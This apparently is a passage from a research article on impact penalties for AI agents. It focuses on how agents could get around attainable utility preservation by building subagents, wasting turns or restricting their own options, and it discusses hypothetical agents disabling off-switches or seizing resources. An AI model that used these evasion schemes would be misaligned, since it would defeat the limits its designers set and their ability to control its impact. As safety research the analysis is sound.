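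A second effect of the same default emerged in Krakovna's exchange with Armstrong. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline can penalise the agent repeatedly for steering, because each time it steers, it averts a crash that the noop would have caused. Suppose an auxiliary reward has a value of 0.9 while the car is whole and 0 once it is wrecked, and the road bends every five turns. The car crashes at once if the agent does nothing at a bend, whereas the rollout after steering shows it intact for five turns and then crashing at the next bend. With γ = 0.9, the difference is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 0.37, and the agent incurs this penalty at every bend.

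An inaction baseline compares the car with one that never left the garage. Both that car and one that someone is steering properly are intact, so this reward adds no penalty for steering. An agent that builds a driver before setting out, and then does nothing, benefits from that comparison for the whole journey. Krakovna acknowledged that this could make it worthwhile to create a subagent, and called it a general issue with inaction rollouts "that needs to be fixed".

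An obvious repair is a better default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues mention this but think it is hard to define without reference to the task. It also runs into the problem of the pacing robot. If the designers put road-following into the rollouts but keep the noop as the comparison action, a subagent can tell the simulated futures from the real one as soon as A fails to follow the road, so they would have to change the comparison action too.

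### Effects that rollouts still miss

By July 2020 Krakovna was arguing that rollouts do not fully solve the problem of delayed effects, even for an agent working alone. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes an agent driving along a straight road towards its goal. A red light and a pedestrian are ahead, and once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving by default. The rollout correctly predicts the collision, so the agent incurs the penalty for it when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. By the time it reaches the light, running the pedestrian over is the default outcome and adds no further penalty, while braking departs from the default and would probably incur one.

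*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) gives a similar case. An agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and after that it has no reason to shut the door.

Neither example contains a subagent, but the same reasoning applies to one. Once A has incurred the lump penalty for what SA is going to do, preventing those actions does not reduce that penalty. Interrupting SA would depart from the noop, so A could incur a second penalty.

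The difficulty comes from the same feature that made the stepwise baseline attractive, which is that it penalises each effect only once. The agent therefore has no reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt, but it also has no reason to close the door. Krakovna's 2020 post and paper both favour returning to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, under which the agent can lower its penalty by undoing harm. To stop it from also undoing its task, the post suggests changing the task reward. If the agent earned 1 for every turn on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue, it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

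### Paying to have fewer options

Within days, Armstrong answered Krakovna's post with another objection to the stepwise baseline. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* argues that this baseline makes an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Such an agent can be exploited, losing reward to its environment and getting nothing in return.

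In his example, a robot earns r the first time it stands on a blue button. The one auxiliary reward pays p the first time the robot stands on a red button, which is seven moves away at the start. A move that changes the distance to the red button from n steps to m incurs a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|. The robot has two routes to the blue button:

- The short route takes 8 moves and passes within three steps of the red button. The distance falls from seven to three and rises to seven again, so the penalties add up to 2p(γ³ − γ⁷).
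- The long route takes 46 moves and leads up to thirty steps away from the red button and back, for a total of 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

Armstrong then lets the robot block itself, as a free action, from moving south, toward the red button, for the next n turns, where n > 30. The best plan for reaching the button is now to wait just above it until the block ends and then take three steps, so the robot incurs a single penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). After that it can take the short route without further penalty, since no step changes how soon it could reach the red button.

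With γ = 0.9, r = 2, p = 1 and n = 31, and with the penalties added up undiscounted as Armstrong does, the rounded results are:

| Plan | Reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Short route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Block south, then short route | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Armstrong presents blocking as better than either route in general, but this depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.22 for blocking and only 0.08 for the short route, so the robot would not block. But the argument does not need such a crude restriction. If the robot could ensure that it never reached the red button in fewer than seven turns, its attainable utility would stay at pγ⁷ throughout the short route, and it would incur no penalty at any γ.

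People usually restrict their future choices because they expect to be tempted, but this robot gives up a move south that it would never make. It does so because the penalty depends on what it could do if it pursued the red button. The subagent's program exploits the same dependence by specifying how SA would respond to a pursuit that A never begins.

Going back to a fixed baseline does not remove the incentive. If the penalty compares the robot with its starting state, or with a robot that has done nothing from the start, the reference value is pγ⁷ throughout. The robot is penalized on every turn that it is fewer than seven steps from the red button, so it would still give up a little reward to make sure that it could not reach the button in fewer than seven steps.

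## What does a fixed do-nothing baseline still prevent?

With a fixed do-nothing baseline, A can't use a subagent to become weaker than the penalty allows, and the pair incurs a penalty if it pushes an auxiliary reward above the level A could have reached alone. But the subagent can still become very powerful. Krakovna had expected AUP to avoid the subagent problem under this baseline. She was right about losses of ability, but Armstrong used a grid world and a short proof to show that this doesn't hold for gains.

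### A comparison that does not reset

The fixed baseline is the inaction baseline, in which A has done nothing since the start. Designers can define "nothing" in at least two ways. In a thought experiment from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, the signal that turns the AI on has to cross an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and the baseline is the world in which the signal is blocked. Krakovna and colleagues instead use an agent that is on but takes the noop every turn. The second definition suits AUP better, because the penalty depends on how well A could pursue each auxiliary reward in the baseline world, and a machine that never started could not pursue any.

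Under the stepwise baseline, A could bring its penalty to zero by doing nothing, but a fixed baseline prevents this. If A builds SA on turn 5 and then does nothing, the penalty on turn 50 still compares a world that contains SA with one in which nobody ever built it.

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that a fixed do-nothing baseline is enough to stop A from using SA to get around a non-indexical penalty such as 20BQ, because the penalty covers SA's changes as well as A's. The baseline's effect on AUP is harder to assess because AUP is indexical.

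### The short corridor and the long one

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* uses a new grid world without teleporters. A moves one square per turn, horizontally or vertically, and the three pieces of SA lie just to its west. The primary reward R0 is 1 the first time any robot moves onto a blue button in the east. The only auxiliary reward, R, is 1 the first time any robot moves onto a red button. A one-way door just west of the blue button lets robots through only eastward.

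The red button only marks a place that the designers want A to avoid, and there is nothing valuable near it. As a reason, Armstrong suggests we can assume that a robot that spends too long there has a small chance of escaping into the real world.

A starts eight turns from the red button, so its attainable utility for R is γ⁸, or about 0.430 with γ = 0.9. If A does nothing, nothing else in this world changes, so the baseline value stays at 0.430 for the whole run. Suppose first that the designers penalise only gains. The penalty each turn is then

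max(0, V(s) − 0.430)

where V(s) is A's attainable utility for R in the actual state. A incurs no penalty while it stays at least eight steps from the red button.

The short corridor to the blue button takes nine turns but passes through the square directly above the red button. From that square A could press the red button in one move, so its attainable utility there is 0.9 and the penalty for that turn is 0.47. The penalties over the seven steps from the start to that square total about 0.99 after discounting. Pressing the blue button on turn 9 is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.387, so a penalty weight of 0.4 is enough to make the short corridor a bad choice.

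A long corridor also leads to the blue button and never brings A within eight steps of the red one. This route takes 28 turns, so the reward is 0.9²⁸, or about 0.052. The end of the route carries no penalty because A can't go back west through the one-way door to reach the red button quickly. Without a subagent, A takes the long corridor, as the designers intended.

Suppose A spends n turns building SA and then sends it down the short corridor. SA presses the blue button on turn 9 + n, so the reward is 0.9^(9+n). This is larger than the 0.9²⁸ A would get by walking whenever n is less than 19. The limit is the same for any discount factor between 0 and 1, because an earlier reward is always worth more. If building takes 5 turns, A gets about 0.229, more than four times the reward for walking. At 18 turns it gets 0.058, still slightly more than walking, and at 19 the two plans give the same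 reward.

This calculation assumes that A can build SA without penalty. A can assemble SA in the same order as before, with a program that begins "Do nothing until you see that A is not optimising reward R." This leaves A's attainable utility at 0.430. Once A is clearly not optimising R, SA can act, but under the fixed baseline it has to respect some permanent restrictions.

### Why A has to give up control

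When SA stands just above the red button, it is one move away from pressing the button. This does not affect the penalty, because V(s) is what A could achieve, and A is still at the start, eight moves away.

| Position | A's attainable utility for R | Penalty that turn | Attainable if every robot pursued R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at the start, no subagent | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| A above the red button, no subagent | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
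| Independent SA above the red button, A at the start | 0.43 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Obedient SA above the red button, A at the start | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The last two rows differ only in whether SA takes orders. If it does, A's best policy for R is to shout "go south!", and SA presses the red button on the next turn. This raises A's attainable utility to 0.9, the same as if A were standing there. To avoid the penalty, an obedient SA would have to take the long corridor too. *Subagents and impact measures* concludes that A can get around the penalty only by giving up some control over SA. If A controls SA completely, SA's abilities are in effect A's own, and the penalty includes them.

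Designers would prefer a penalty based on the last column. To compute it, they would have to specify in advance what counts as a subagent and which policies it could have followed. Armstrong doubts that this makes sense for everything A might set in motion, such as a rolling boulder.

Without the one-way door, A has an even stronger reason to build SA. The square above the red button is at least seven moves into a nine-move route, so a robot on the blue button could walk back to the red one in at most three moves. Any route to the blue button would then bring A within eight steps of the red one. A's penalties would total at least 0.83 before discounting, whereas it would incur none if it stayed at the start while an independent SA made the trip. Building SA therefore gives a lower penalty than any other way of pressing the blue button. It could still be A's best plan even if A incurred a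 small penalty for mistakes during assembly.

### What the subagent still may not do

A fixed do-nothing baseline still deters SA from pressing the red button. Suppose the button lies in the short corridor, so that every robot going that way has to step on it. If A builds an SA that will take this route, A's best policy for R is to wait for SA to arrive. A's attainable utility starts to rise as soon as SA exists and reaches 1 when SA steps on the button. If SA starts seven moves away, the penalties over the trip add up to about 2.25 before discounting, far more than the blue button is worth, so SA would have to take the long way round. It could still pass close to the red button without affecting the penalty, as long as it was never going to press it.

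A variation in the same post shows the difference between the two kinds of restriction. Let R′ be a reward that a robot triggers only by staying on the red button for an odd number of turns. SA can take the short corridor, pause for one extra turn on the red button, and walk on. It spends two turns there, so it does not trigger R′ and A incurs no penalty.

If A made exactly the same movements, including the pause, it would still incur a penalty. As A approached the red button, its attainable utility for R′ would rise, because this value depends on the best policy for R′, which would not include the extra turn. Promising to cancel the effect does not help A, because the penalty depends on what A could do if it broke the promise, whereas for SA it depends only on what SA actually does.

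### Penalising losses instead

Suppose the designers penalise A only for becoming less able to achieve R. In a rearranged world, A starts 15 turns from the red button, so the baseline value is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.206. The penalty is max(0, 0.206 − V(s)), so A is penalised only when it is more than 15 turns from the button. The red button is near the middle of this map, so A can take the long route to the blue button without penalty.

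A can also build SA and send it directly to the blue button. This finishes the task sooner but does not get around the penalty. A still has its legs and the same 15 turns to the red button, so it is no weaker than before.

To test the penalty properly, Armstrong removes SA's legs. A can now make a mobile subagent only by giving SA its own legs, after which A can't move. If SA ignores orders, there are two possibilities:

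- SA doesn't reach the red button within 15 turns. A can't get there either, so its attainable utility is below 0.206. If SA never goes there, the value is 0 and A incurs a penalty of 0.206 every turn.
- SA reaches the red button within 15 turns. A's attainable utility is at least 0.206 on the way, so there is no penalty yet. But R pays only once. After SA presses the button, nobody can earn R again, and A's attainable utility falls to 0 for good.

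In the first case, if SA never goes to the red button, the discounted penalties total about 2.06, counted from the turn when A gives up its legs. In the second case, SA can delay the loss but can't prevent it. If it presses the button on turn 15, the discounted penalties after that still total about 0.38, counted from the start.

These sums are large because the baseline never resets. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, A would be penalized only once, by 0.206, when it handed over its legs. Repeating the penalty also has a drawback, the offsetting described earlier. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with the inaction baseline put the rescued vase back on the belt whenever the penalty for removing it was above zero.

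An obedient SA avoids the loss. A can't walk, but it can order SA onto the red button, so A's attainable utility stays high as long as SA is close enough to the button. A can then send SA past the red button to the blue one. SA never has to press red, as long as it would if ordered to. A therefore needs a subagent it can control when the designers penalise losses, whereas it benefits from one it can't control when they penalise gains.

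### Excess power

Armstrong proved that this pattern does not depend on these maps. For each auxiliary reward k, write v_k(s, π) for the amount of that reward that policy π would collect from state s, and V_k(s) for the largest such amount over all of A's policies. The penalty is

D_A(s; s′) = Σ_k w_k f(V_k(s) − V_k(s′))

where s is the actual state, s′ the baseline state, w_k a positive weight and f the value-difference function. Krakovna and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. Armstrong reversed it so that a positive difference means that A has become more able to achieve the goal. An increasing f therefore penalises gains, and a decreasing f penalises losses.

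A's *excess power* for reward k is V_k(s) − V_k(s′). A's actions don't change the baseline, so V_k(s′) acts as a constant.

Once SA exists, the amount A can achieve depends on how SA responds. Suppose A has programmed SA so that whenever A follows policy π_A, SA follows the policy σ(π_A). A's excess power is then

P_k(A) = max over π_A of v_k(s, [π_A, σ(π_A)]) − V_k(s′)

where the square brackets mean that both policies run together. In this formula A can choose its own policy freely, but SA's program fixes the response. The excess power of the pair is what A and SA could achieve if both of them pursued reward k:

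P_k(A, SA) = max over π_A and π_SA of v_k(s, [π_A, π_SA]) − V_k(s′)

The pair's excess power is never smaller than A's. The pair can achieve anything A could achieve with SA responding as programmed, because SA can choose that same response. The pair can also try every other combination of policies.

D_(A,SA) is the penalty calculated with the pair's excess power instead of A's. The designers would like to keep this penalty low, but they can't compute it without a general definition of a subagent, so they can only apply D_A. The penalty *extends* to the pair if D_(A,SA) ≤ D_A, because then keeping A's penalty low also keeps the pair's penalty low.

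### What the proof shows for losses and gains

For losses, take f(x) = −min(0, x), which is zero for gains and equals the size of the loss otherwise. This function never increases as x increases. Since P_k(A, SA) ≥ P_k(A), it follows that

f(P_k(A, SA)) ≤ f(P_k(A))

for every k. Multiplying by the positive weights and adding up gives D_(A,SA) ≤ D_A, so the penalty extends to the pair. The argument uses only the direction of f. It works equally well if V_k stands for the reachability of a state or for attainable reward.

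The legless subagent is an example. Suppose A has given up its legs, and an independent SA is ten moves from the red button and does not intend to go there. A's excess power is 0 − 0.206, so its penalty is 0.206. Together they could press the button for a value of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, so the pair's excess power is about +0.143 and its penalty would be zero. If anything, the penalty on A is stricter than a penalty on the pair would be.

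When the penalty counts only gains, f(x) = max(0, x). This function never decreases as x increases, so the inequality reverses and D_(A,SA) is at least as large as D_A. A low penalty for A therefore no longer implies a low penalty for the pair. In the short corridor, with an independent SA above the red button, D_A is zero and D_(A,SA) is 0.47.

A weaker limit remains. Let π_A now be the policy that A actually follows. A's attainable utility is the maximum over all its policies, so the actual one can't yield more:

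v_k(s, [π_A, σ(π_A)]) − V_k(s′) ≤ P_k(A)

Let d_A be the penalty calculated from the left-hand side, which is based on how much of each auxiliary reward A and SA will actually produce. Applying f to both sides and summing gives d_A ≤ D_A. If A keeps its penalty low, the pair won't produce much more of any auxiliary reward than A could have produced in the baseline world. The inequality doesn't limit how much they could produce if they tried.

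AUP normally uses the absolute difference, which is the sum of the two cases:

|x| = max(0, x) − min(0, x)

The gains part of the penalty limits only what the pair does, while the losses part limits what the pair is able to do. Adding the two results gives

d_A(gains) + D_(A,SA)(losses) ≤ D_A(absolute)

The pair's ability to achieve the auxiliary rewards therefore can't fall much, but it can rise a great deal. Armstrong noted that the reverse would have been better for a low-impact agent.

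### Satisfying both limits at once

With the absolute difference, A must control its subagent SA just enough that A's own attainable utility neither falls nor rises. Suppose A starts eight turns from the red button and gives SA the only pair of legs. To keep A's attainable utility at 0.430, SA must always be ready to press the red button on request, taking exactly eight turns to do it. If SA is next to the button when the order comes, it can wait seven turns and step onto it on the eighth. On the map without the one-way door, SA could meet this requirement while walking to the blue button, since it would never be more than eight steps from the red one.

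Armstrong compares this to a rule about how much cash he carries. He could keep the amount low by spending it, but still have a bank card so he could always withdraw more.

In his general version, SA cripples A, with A's help, until A can only do nothing or ask SA to increase a particular auxiliary reward. For each reward, SA must produce no more while A is silent than A could have obtained in the baseline world, and it must be able to produce at least that much if A asks. SA can then limit its help so that A's attainable utility matches the baseline, and A never asks.

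Armstrong thinks a powerful SA could meet both conditions for AUP. But those conditions apply only once SA is powerful enough, and the proof doesn't show how SA becomes that powerful. If SA crippled A before SA could answer every request, A's attainable utilities would drop below the baseline, and A would incur the penalty for losses until SA could answer them all.

*Subagents and impact measures* describes an extreme version of the idea, in which a subagent, SA, has A boxed inside it. A never says anything, and SA has promised to obey A in circumstances that will never arise. Together they are in effect the original agent with the smaller penalty d instead of D.

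### From AUP towards twenty billion questions

With a fixed baseline, the penalty still restricts what the subagent SA does, but it no longer restricts what SA is able to do. In the corridor with teleporters, the baseline still keeps A from learning to teleport, but it only keeps SA off the red button, assuming the reward counts any robot that lands there.

In the comments on *Appendix*, Armstrong summarised the original rule roughly as "Don't let the expected value of R change", assuming that A will maximise R. He wrote that a subagent removes this assumption, leaving either the rest of the rule or nothing. The stepwise baseline without rollouts leaves nothing. The fixed baseline leaves a rule close to 20BQ, which also limits changes in the world rather than changes in what an agent could do. Armstrong suggested that the penalty may never have properly expressed the assumption that A is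 a maximiser.

Being reduced to 20BQ would matter less if the auxiliary rewards were as numerous and varied as the variables in 20BQ. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* gives as examples the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The designers would need millions or billions of them. They would then compare the probability of each combination of values with the AI on and with the AI off, and one version of the penalty is the largest difference between these probabilities:

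max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here V_w is the list of values that the variables take in world w, X means the AI is on, and ¬X means it is off. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set every variable to any value. They want to use so many variables that the AI can't gain this power without disturbing some of them.

AUP doesn't need such variety while A works alone, since one auxiliary reward was enough in the corridor with teleporters. But Armstrong expects that an independent SA can probably become very powerful without noticeably raising any of the auxiliary rewards, unless the designers choose them as carefully as the variables in 20BQ. SA could then take complete control of those rewards.

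AUP's remaining limit on gains is also looser than 20BQ, because the inequality d_A ≤ D_A compares what happens with the best that A could have achieved in the baseline world, not with what would have happened there. Suppose an auxiliary reward pays 1 for every turn that the warehouse vase is on its shelf, and the idle robot is two moves from shelving it. The baseline value is 0.81/(1 − 0.9), or 8.1. A subagent that put the vase on the shelf every other turn would produce at most about 5.26, well below this limit. 20BQ would register the change if one of its variables recorded where the vase was. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures* similarly concluded from AUP's formula that A can achieve an auxiliary goal without the penalty by building a subagent slightly worse at that goal than A itself and setting it loose.

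Turner had another objection to the comparison with 20BQ. Armstrong had suggested that a set of auxiliary rewards rich enough to work in general would be similar to 20BQ, and would probably make the agent do nothing. Under *Appendix*, Turner replied that this wasn't necessarily true, and gave two examples that he claimed don't look like 20BQ. The first is the set of all linear functions of the agent's camera pixels, where each reward multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed number and adds up the results. The second is a maximally spread-out distribution over rewards that depend on the agent's observations.

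He has a point about the content of these rewards. There are many of them, but they all concern what A observes, while the variables in 20BQ describe the world whether or not A observes it. So a set of auxiliary rewards can be rich without listing many facts about distant places, and without stopping A from acting.

But this doesn't help AUP much against an independent subagent. If every auxiliary reward depends on A's camera, the remaining limit on gains applies only to what the camera records. SA could build a second warehouse out of view without changing any pixels. To prevent this, the designers would need rewards that also depend on places A can't see. Such rewards would be closer to the variables in 20BQ.

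## Does penalising gains in the agent's own goal stop it?

Penalising gains in the agent's own goal blocks the subagent Armstrong first described, but not a slightly different one. In his reply of 27 February 2020, Turner dropped the auxiliary rewards and penalised the agent for becoming more able to earn its primary reward. The commenter Ofer, and then Armstrong, found that A could still avoid the penalty for building a subagent by making the subagent waste one turn. Krakovna and Rohin Shah doubted that the new penalty measured power at all.

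### Why Turner dropped the auxiliary rewards

Two weeks earlier, TurnTrout (2020) had proposed in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". In other words, an AI with the wrong goal is dangerous mainly because power would help it reach that goal, and it would have to take that power from people.

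Turner concludes that an agent with no reason to gain power has no reason to cause a catastrophe. The commenter Joe Collman objected that Turner's wording does not support this conclusion. People teleported to the moon tend to die because they lack oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would survive with oxygen. Collman suggested a stronger wording, which says that if the best policy for a goal that isn't outright malicious is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason. Turner allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war, but thought that the pressure towards catastrophic policies usually comes from power-seeking.

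In his reply to Armstrong, Turner starts with an auxiliary reward of 1 for every turn the agent is switched on, which looks like a good proxy for power. An agent that hoards resources or takes over the world becomes much better at staying on, so it should incur a penalty. But a very capable agent could avoid this penalty by using Armstrong's subagent, programmed to keep the agent's chances of staying on at their original level whenever the agent tried to maximise survival.

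Turner's repair follows from asking what the agent wants power for. It wants power in order to earn more of its primary reward, R0, so he measures the agent's ability to earn R0. Write Q₀ for the Q-value of the primary reward. His equation 2 sets the penalty at

λ · |Q₀(s, a) − Q₀(s, ∅)| / Q₀(s, ∅)

Armstrong's original subagent could treat A differently depending on whether A was pursuing an auxiliary reward, which A never did. This doesn't work here because A does pursue R0. If SA limited A's ability to earn R0, A would lose reward it was trying to get, and Turner asks why A would build such a subagent.

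One possible answer is that A does not maximise R0. It maximises R_AUP, which is R0 minus the penalty, so perhaps its ability to earn R_AUP could soar while its ability to earn R0 stayed flat. Turner rules this out with a bound. Let V₀(s) be the most R0 that A could collect from state s, and V_AUP(s) the most penalised reward. Then

V₀(s) ≥ V_AUP(s)

in every state. The penalty is never negative, so whatever policy earns the most R_AUP earns at least that much R0. If the designers keep V₀ down, they keep V_AUP down too.

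Turner points out in a footnote that the bound leaves a gap. If V₀ is 0.8 and penalties hold V_AUP to 0.3, A can still raise V_AUP to 0.8 by getting rid of the penalties, with no change in V₀. Turner did not think this was a big deal, but Ofer and Armstrong used this gap.

### From equation 2 to equation 5

Equation 2 has other faults, which Turner fixes one at a time. An example shows what each change does. The warehouse robot gets a primary reward of 1, once, for reaching a loading bay three moves away. With γ = 0.9, V₀ is 0.81 if the robot sets off now, and Q₀(s, ∅) is 0.729 because it waits one move first.

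A Q-value includes the reward that the agent collects on the current turn. Equation 2 therefore penalises the agent for earning reward as well as for becoming more powerful. Equation 3 leaves out the current turn's reward and compares only what the agent could earn afterwards:

λ · |E[V₀(s_a)] − E[V₀(s_∅)]| / Q₀(s, ∅)

Here s_a is the state that follows action a, s_∅ is the state that follows doing nothing, and E is the expected value. The agent can now collect any amount of reward immediately, as long as its future prospects stay the same. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe to let an agent maximise R0 one turn at a time.

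The denominator causes the next problem. It grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty for a given gain shrinks. Turner thinks it should be the other way round. An agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 of the maximum reward by being more useful and taking basic security precautions, whereas going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people. He also worries that a superintelligent agent's prospects hardly change whatever happens to it, since it could do nearly as well from inside a box. Equation 4 therefore divides by what the agent would lose by doing nothing for a turn:

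λ · |E[V₀(s_a)] − E[V₀(s_∅)]| / (V₀(s) − Q₀(s, ∅))

When little is at stake on a single turn, the denominator is small too, so the penalty does not vanish. By contrast, the earlier equations would barely penalise the agent for preventing a planned shutdown, because it could still do so a turn later. If the denominator is exactly zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

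The last change removes the penalty for losses. A cautious plan often leaves the agent less able to earn R0 than its best plan would, and the designers don't want to discourage caution. Equation 5 counts only gains:

λ · max(E[V₀(s_a)] − E[V₀(s_∅)], 0) / (V₀(s) − Q₀(s, ∅))

For the robot, the four penalties are:

| Penalty | First step, three moves from the bay | Last step, onto the bay |
|---|---|---|
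| Equation 2 | 0.11λ | 0.11λ |
| Equation 3 | 0.12λ | 1.11λ |
| Equation 4 | 1.11λ | 10λ |
| Equation 5 | 1.11λ | 0 |

Equations 3 and 4 give the last step a large penalty because the robot can earn R0 only once. When it reaches the bay, the reward it can still earn drops to zero, and equation 5 doesn't penalise that drop.

Turner says the final penalty is generally at most λ. Here it is slightly more, λ/γ, because the numerator measures value from the next turn onward and the denominator measures it from this turn. The penalty is the same for every step before the last, however long the journey. A robot three moves away therefore sets off only if λ is below about 0.38, and a robot ten moves away only if λ is below about 0.06. Above those values the robot stays where it is, even though walking to the loading bay is not an attempt to gain power.

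Equation 5 works much better when the agent has a modest way of earning reward as well as a dangerous one. Suppose a paperclip machine can make 1 clip per turn, or spend one turn seizing the factory and then make 100 clips per turn. With γ = 0.9, seizing the factory is worth 900 in discounted reward and modest production is worth 10. Making a clip carries no penalty because it leaves the option of seizing the factory unchanged. Seizing the factory raises the discounted reward the machine can attain from 900 to 1,000, and dividing this increase by 90 gives a penalty of 1.11λ. If λ is above about 801, the machine makes one clip per turn and doesn't seize the factory.

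Turner hoped designers could find a suitable λ by starting high and lowering it slowly until the agent did something useful. He argued that this would avoid catastrophe as long as equation 5 penalised catastrophic plans sufficiently more than reasonable ones, for instance ten times as much. The paperclip machine meets that condition easily. The robot shows that the agent can also be useless at a high λ for reasons unrelated to danger.

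### A check on the off-switch

Turner tested the final equation in a small grid world. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but the designers will switch it off before it gets there unless it disables a red off-switch. The designers want it to leave the switch alone.

With the original penalty on auxiliary rewards and no rollouts, the agent disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less. Its only sizeable penalty came from reaching the goal, which ended the level and reduced every auxiliary attainable utility to zero. That penalty was about λ, so finishing was worth about 1 − λ. With equation 5, the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. Finishing was no longer penalised, but following its best policy on the way to the goal now was.

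The result is encouraging because it gives designers a wider range of safe values for λ. But an agent that does nothing also passes this test, so in a world where the designers want the agent to accept being switched off, the test can't distinguish avoiding power from not acting at all. Turner called the test a sanity check and left open whether equation 5 would produce the mild behaviour he wanted in richer worlds.

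### A subagent that wastes a turn

Turner printed Armstrong's counterexample at the end of his post and credited it originally to Ofer. It again relies on A incurring no penalty for doing nothing once SA exists, so A only needs a way to build SA with little penalty.

Suppose that SA takes N turns to build and that building it is close to the best way to earn R0. A writes SA's program first, and the program makes SA's behaviour depend on when A finishes building it. If A finishes after N turns, SA holds A back for one turn and then pursues R0 as well as it can. If A finishes one turn late, SA pursues R0 immediately.

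With N = 3 and five further turns of work for SA, A's options on the first turn are:

| | A builds on turn 1 | A does nothing on turn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Turns 1 to 3 | Turns 2 to 4 |
| SA holds A back | Turn 4 | Never |
| SA works towards R0 | Turns 5 to 9 | Turns 5 to 9 |
| Reward arrives | Turn 9 | Turn 9 |

At the start of turn 2, the reward is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, in both cases, so the measured difference is zero. The same is true if A has already started and considers pausing on turn 2 or turn 3. A one-turn pause leaves the reward's value unchanged because SA makes up for it by not waiting.

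Without the wasted turn, SA would reach the goal on turn 8. Discounted to turn 1, this would be worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 instead of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. But each of the three building turns would carry a penalty of λ/γ, for a discounted total of about 3.0λ. If λ is above roughly 0.016, A does better by wasting the turn. Raising λ makes wasting the turn more attractive, so Turner's plan of starting with a high λ and working down gives no protection.

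V₀ is the same whether A builds SA or pauses, so SA does not have to hide anything about A's ability to earn R₀. But if A builds SA, A will soon be able to collect all of V₀ without any penalty, so V_AUP rises to V₀, which the bound allows.

Equation 5 complicates the example if we apply it literally. After A has fixed the program, pausing once is as good as any other action, so the denominator and numerator are both zero. Under Turner's rule, A then does nothing on turn 2. This uses up its free pause, so every later turn of building would carry a penalty. To avoid this, A would need an option slightly better than doing nothing on each building turn, even though it never takes that option. The denominator would then stay above zero. This makes the trick harder to arrange, but it is a weak defence because it depends on how the formula treats an exact tie.

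Turner did not rely on the rule for ties. He wrote that the problem had survived all his other improvements, which he took as some, though not strong, evidence that it was harder than the earlier ones. People had often told him that some problem doomed AUP, and the problem had usually turned out to be a fixable design choice. When Armstrong added that the underlying fault was A's ability to restrict its own future actions, Turner "basically" agreed and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do so.

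He had also argued that the choice of noop hardly mattered, and that even a randomly chosen action would work unless it systematically helped the agent. The counterexample suggests that A's ability to predict the action matters more than which action is chosen. If A knows which action the penalty uses for comparison, it can design a subagent around that action and then repeat the action forever.

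### Does the agent's own goal measure power?

Krakovna made a more basic objection, that agent-reward AUP can't avoid side effects "even in principle". Designers want an impact penalty because R₀ leaves out things they care about, and a penalty defined entirely by R₀ leaves out the same things. If the warehouse robot's reward doesn't depend on the vase, breaking it leaves V₀ unchanged and incurs no penalty. Random auxiliary rewards might at least depend on the vase, and designers can use them to penalise losses of ability.

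Krakovna extended this to catastrophes. Suppose an AI earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory, and one of them escapes and causes a pandemic. If the pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, equation 5 doesn't penalise the AI for causing it, but does penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks, because this makes it better at designing viruses. Pandemics, accidental nuclear wars and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world, so she was not convinced that power-seeking would be the main route to catastrophe.

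Shah thought that AUP lost its main advantage when Turner removed the auxiliary rewards. An agent working on R0 is not following the best policy for its auxiliary rewards, so the amount it could earn from them can change as it works. Those changes are a good sign of power, although a subagent can game them. But in a world without chance events, a perfect planner knows from the start how much R0 it will earn, so that expectation never changes. A penalty on R0 therefore gets its signal only from comparing the agent's policy with a worse one, such as idling for a turn.

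Shah also analysed a simplified case in which the scaling term is constant, R0 depends only on the state, and the noop freezes the whole world. The penalty for being in state s is then effectively k · V₀(s), where k is a constant, so it deters the agent from reaching states in proportion to how good they are for R0. Shah compared this to *satisficing*, in which an agent settles for a good enough result, and *quantilization*, in which it picks at random from its better options. He would rather use either of those because they are simpler and easier to understand.

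Both critics expected the penalty to work directly against the task. Krakovna said the agent would probably either do nothing or just optimise its reward, depending on λ. This happens to the robot on its way to the loading bay, since the only plan that earns any reward is also the best one. The paperclip machine is a counterexample, but it depends on a modest action that gives reward immediately. When the reward comes later, another commenter said, an agent that can earn 1 by repeating some action might never start a longer sequence that earns more per turn, even if the sequence involves no general gain in resources.

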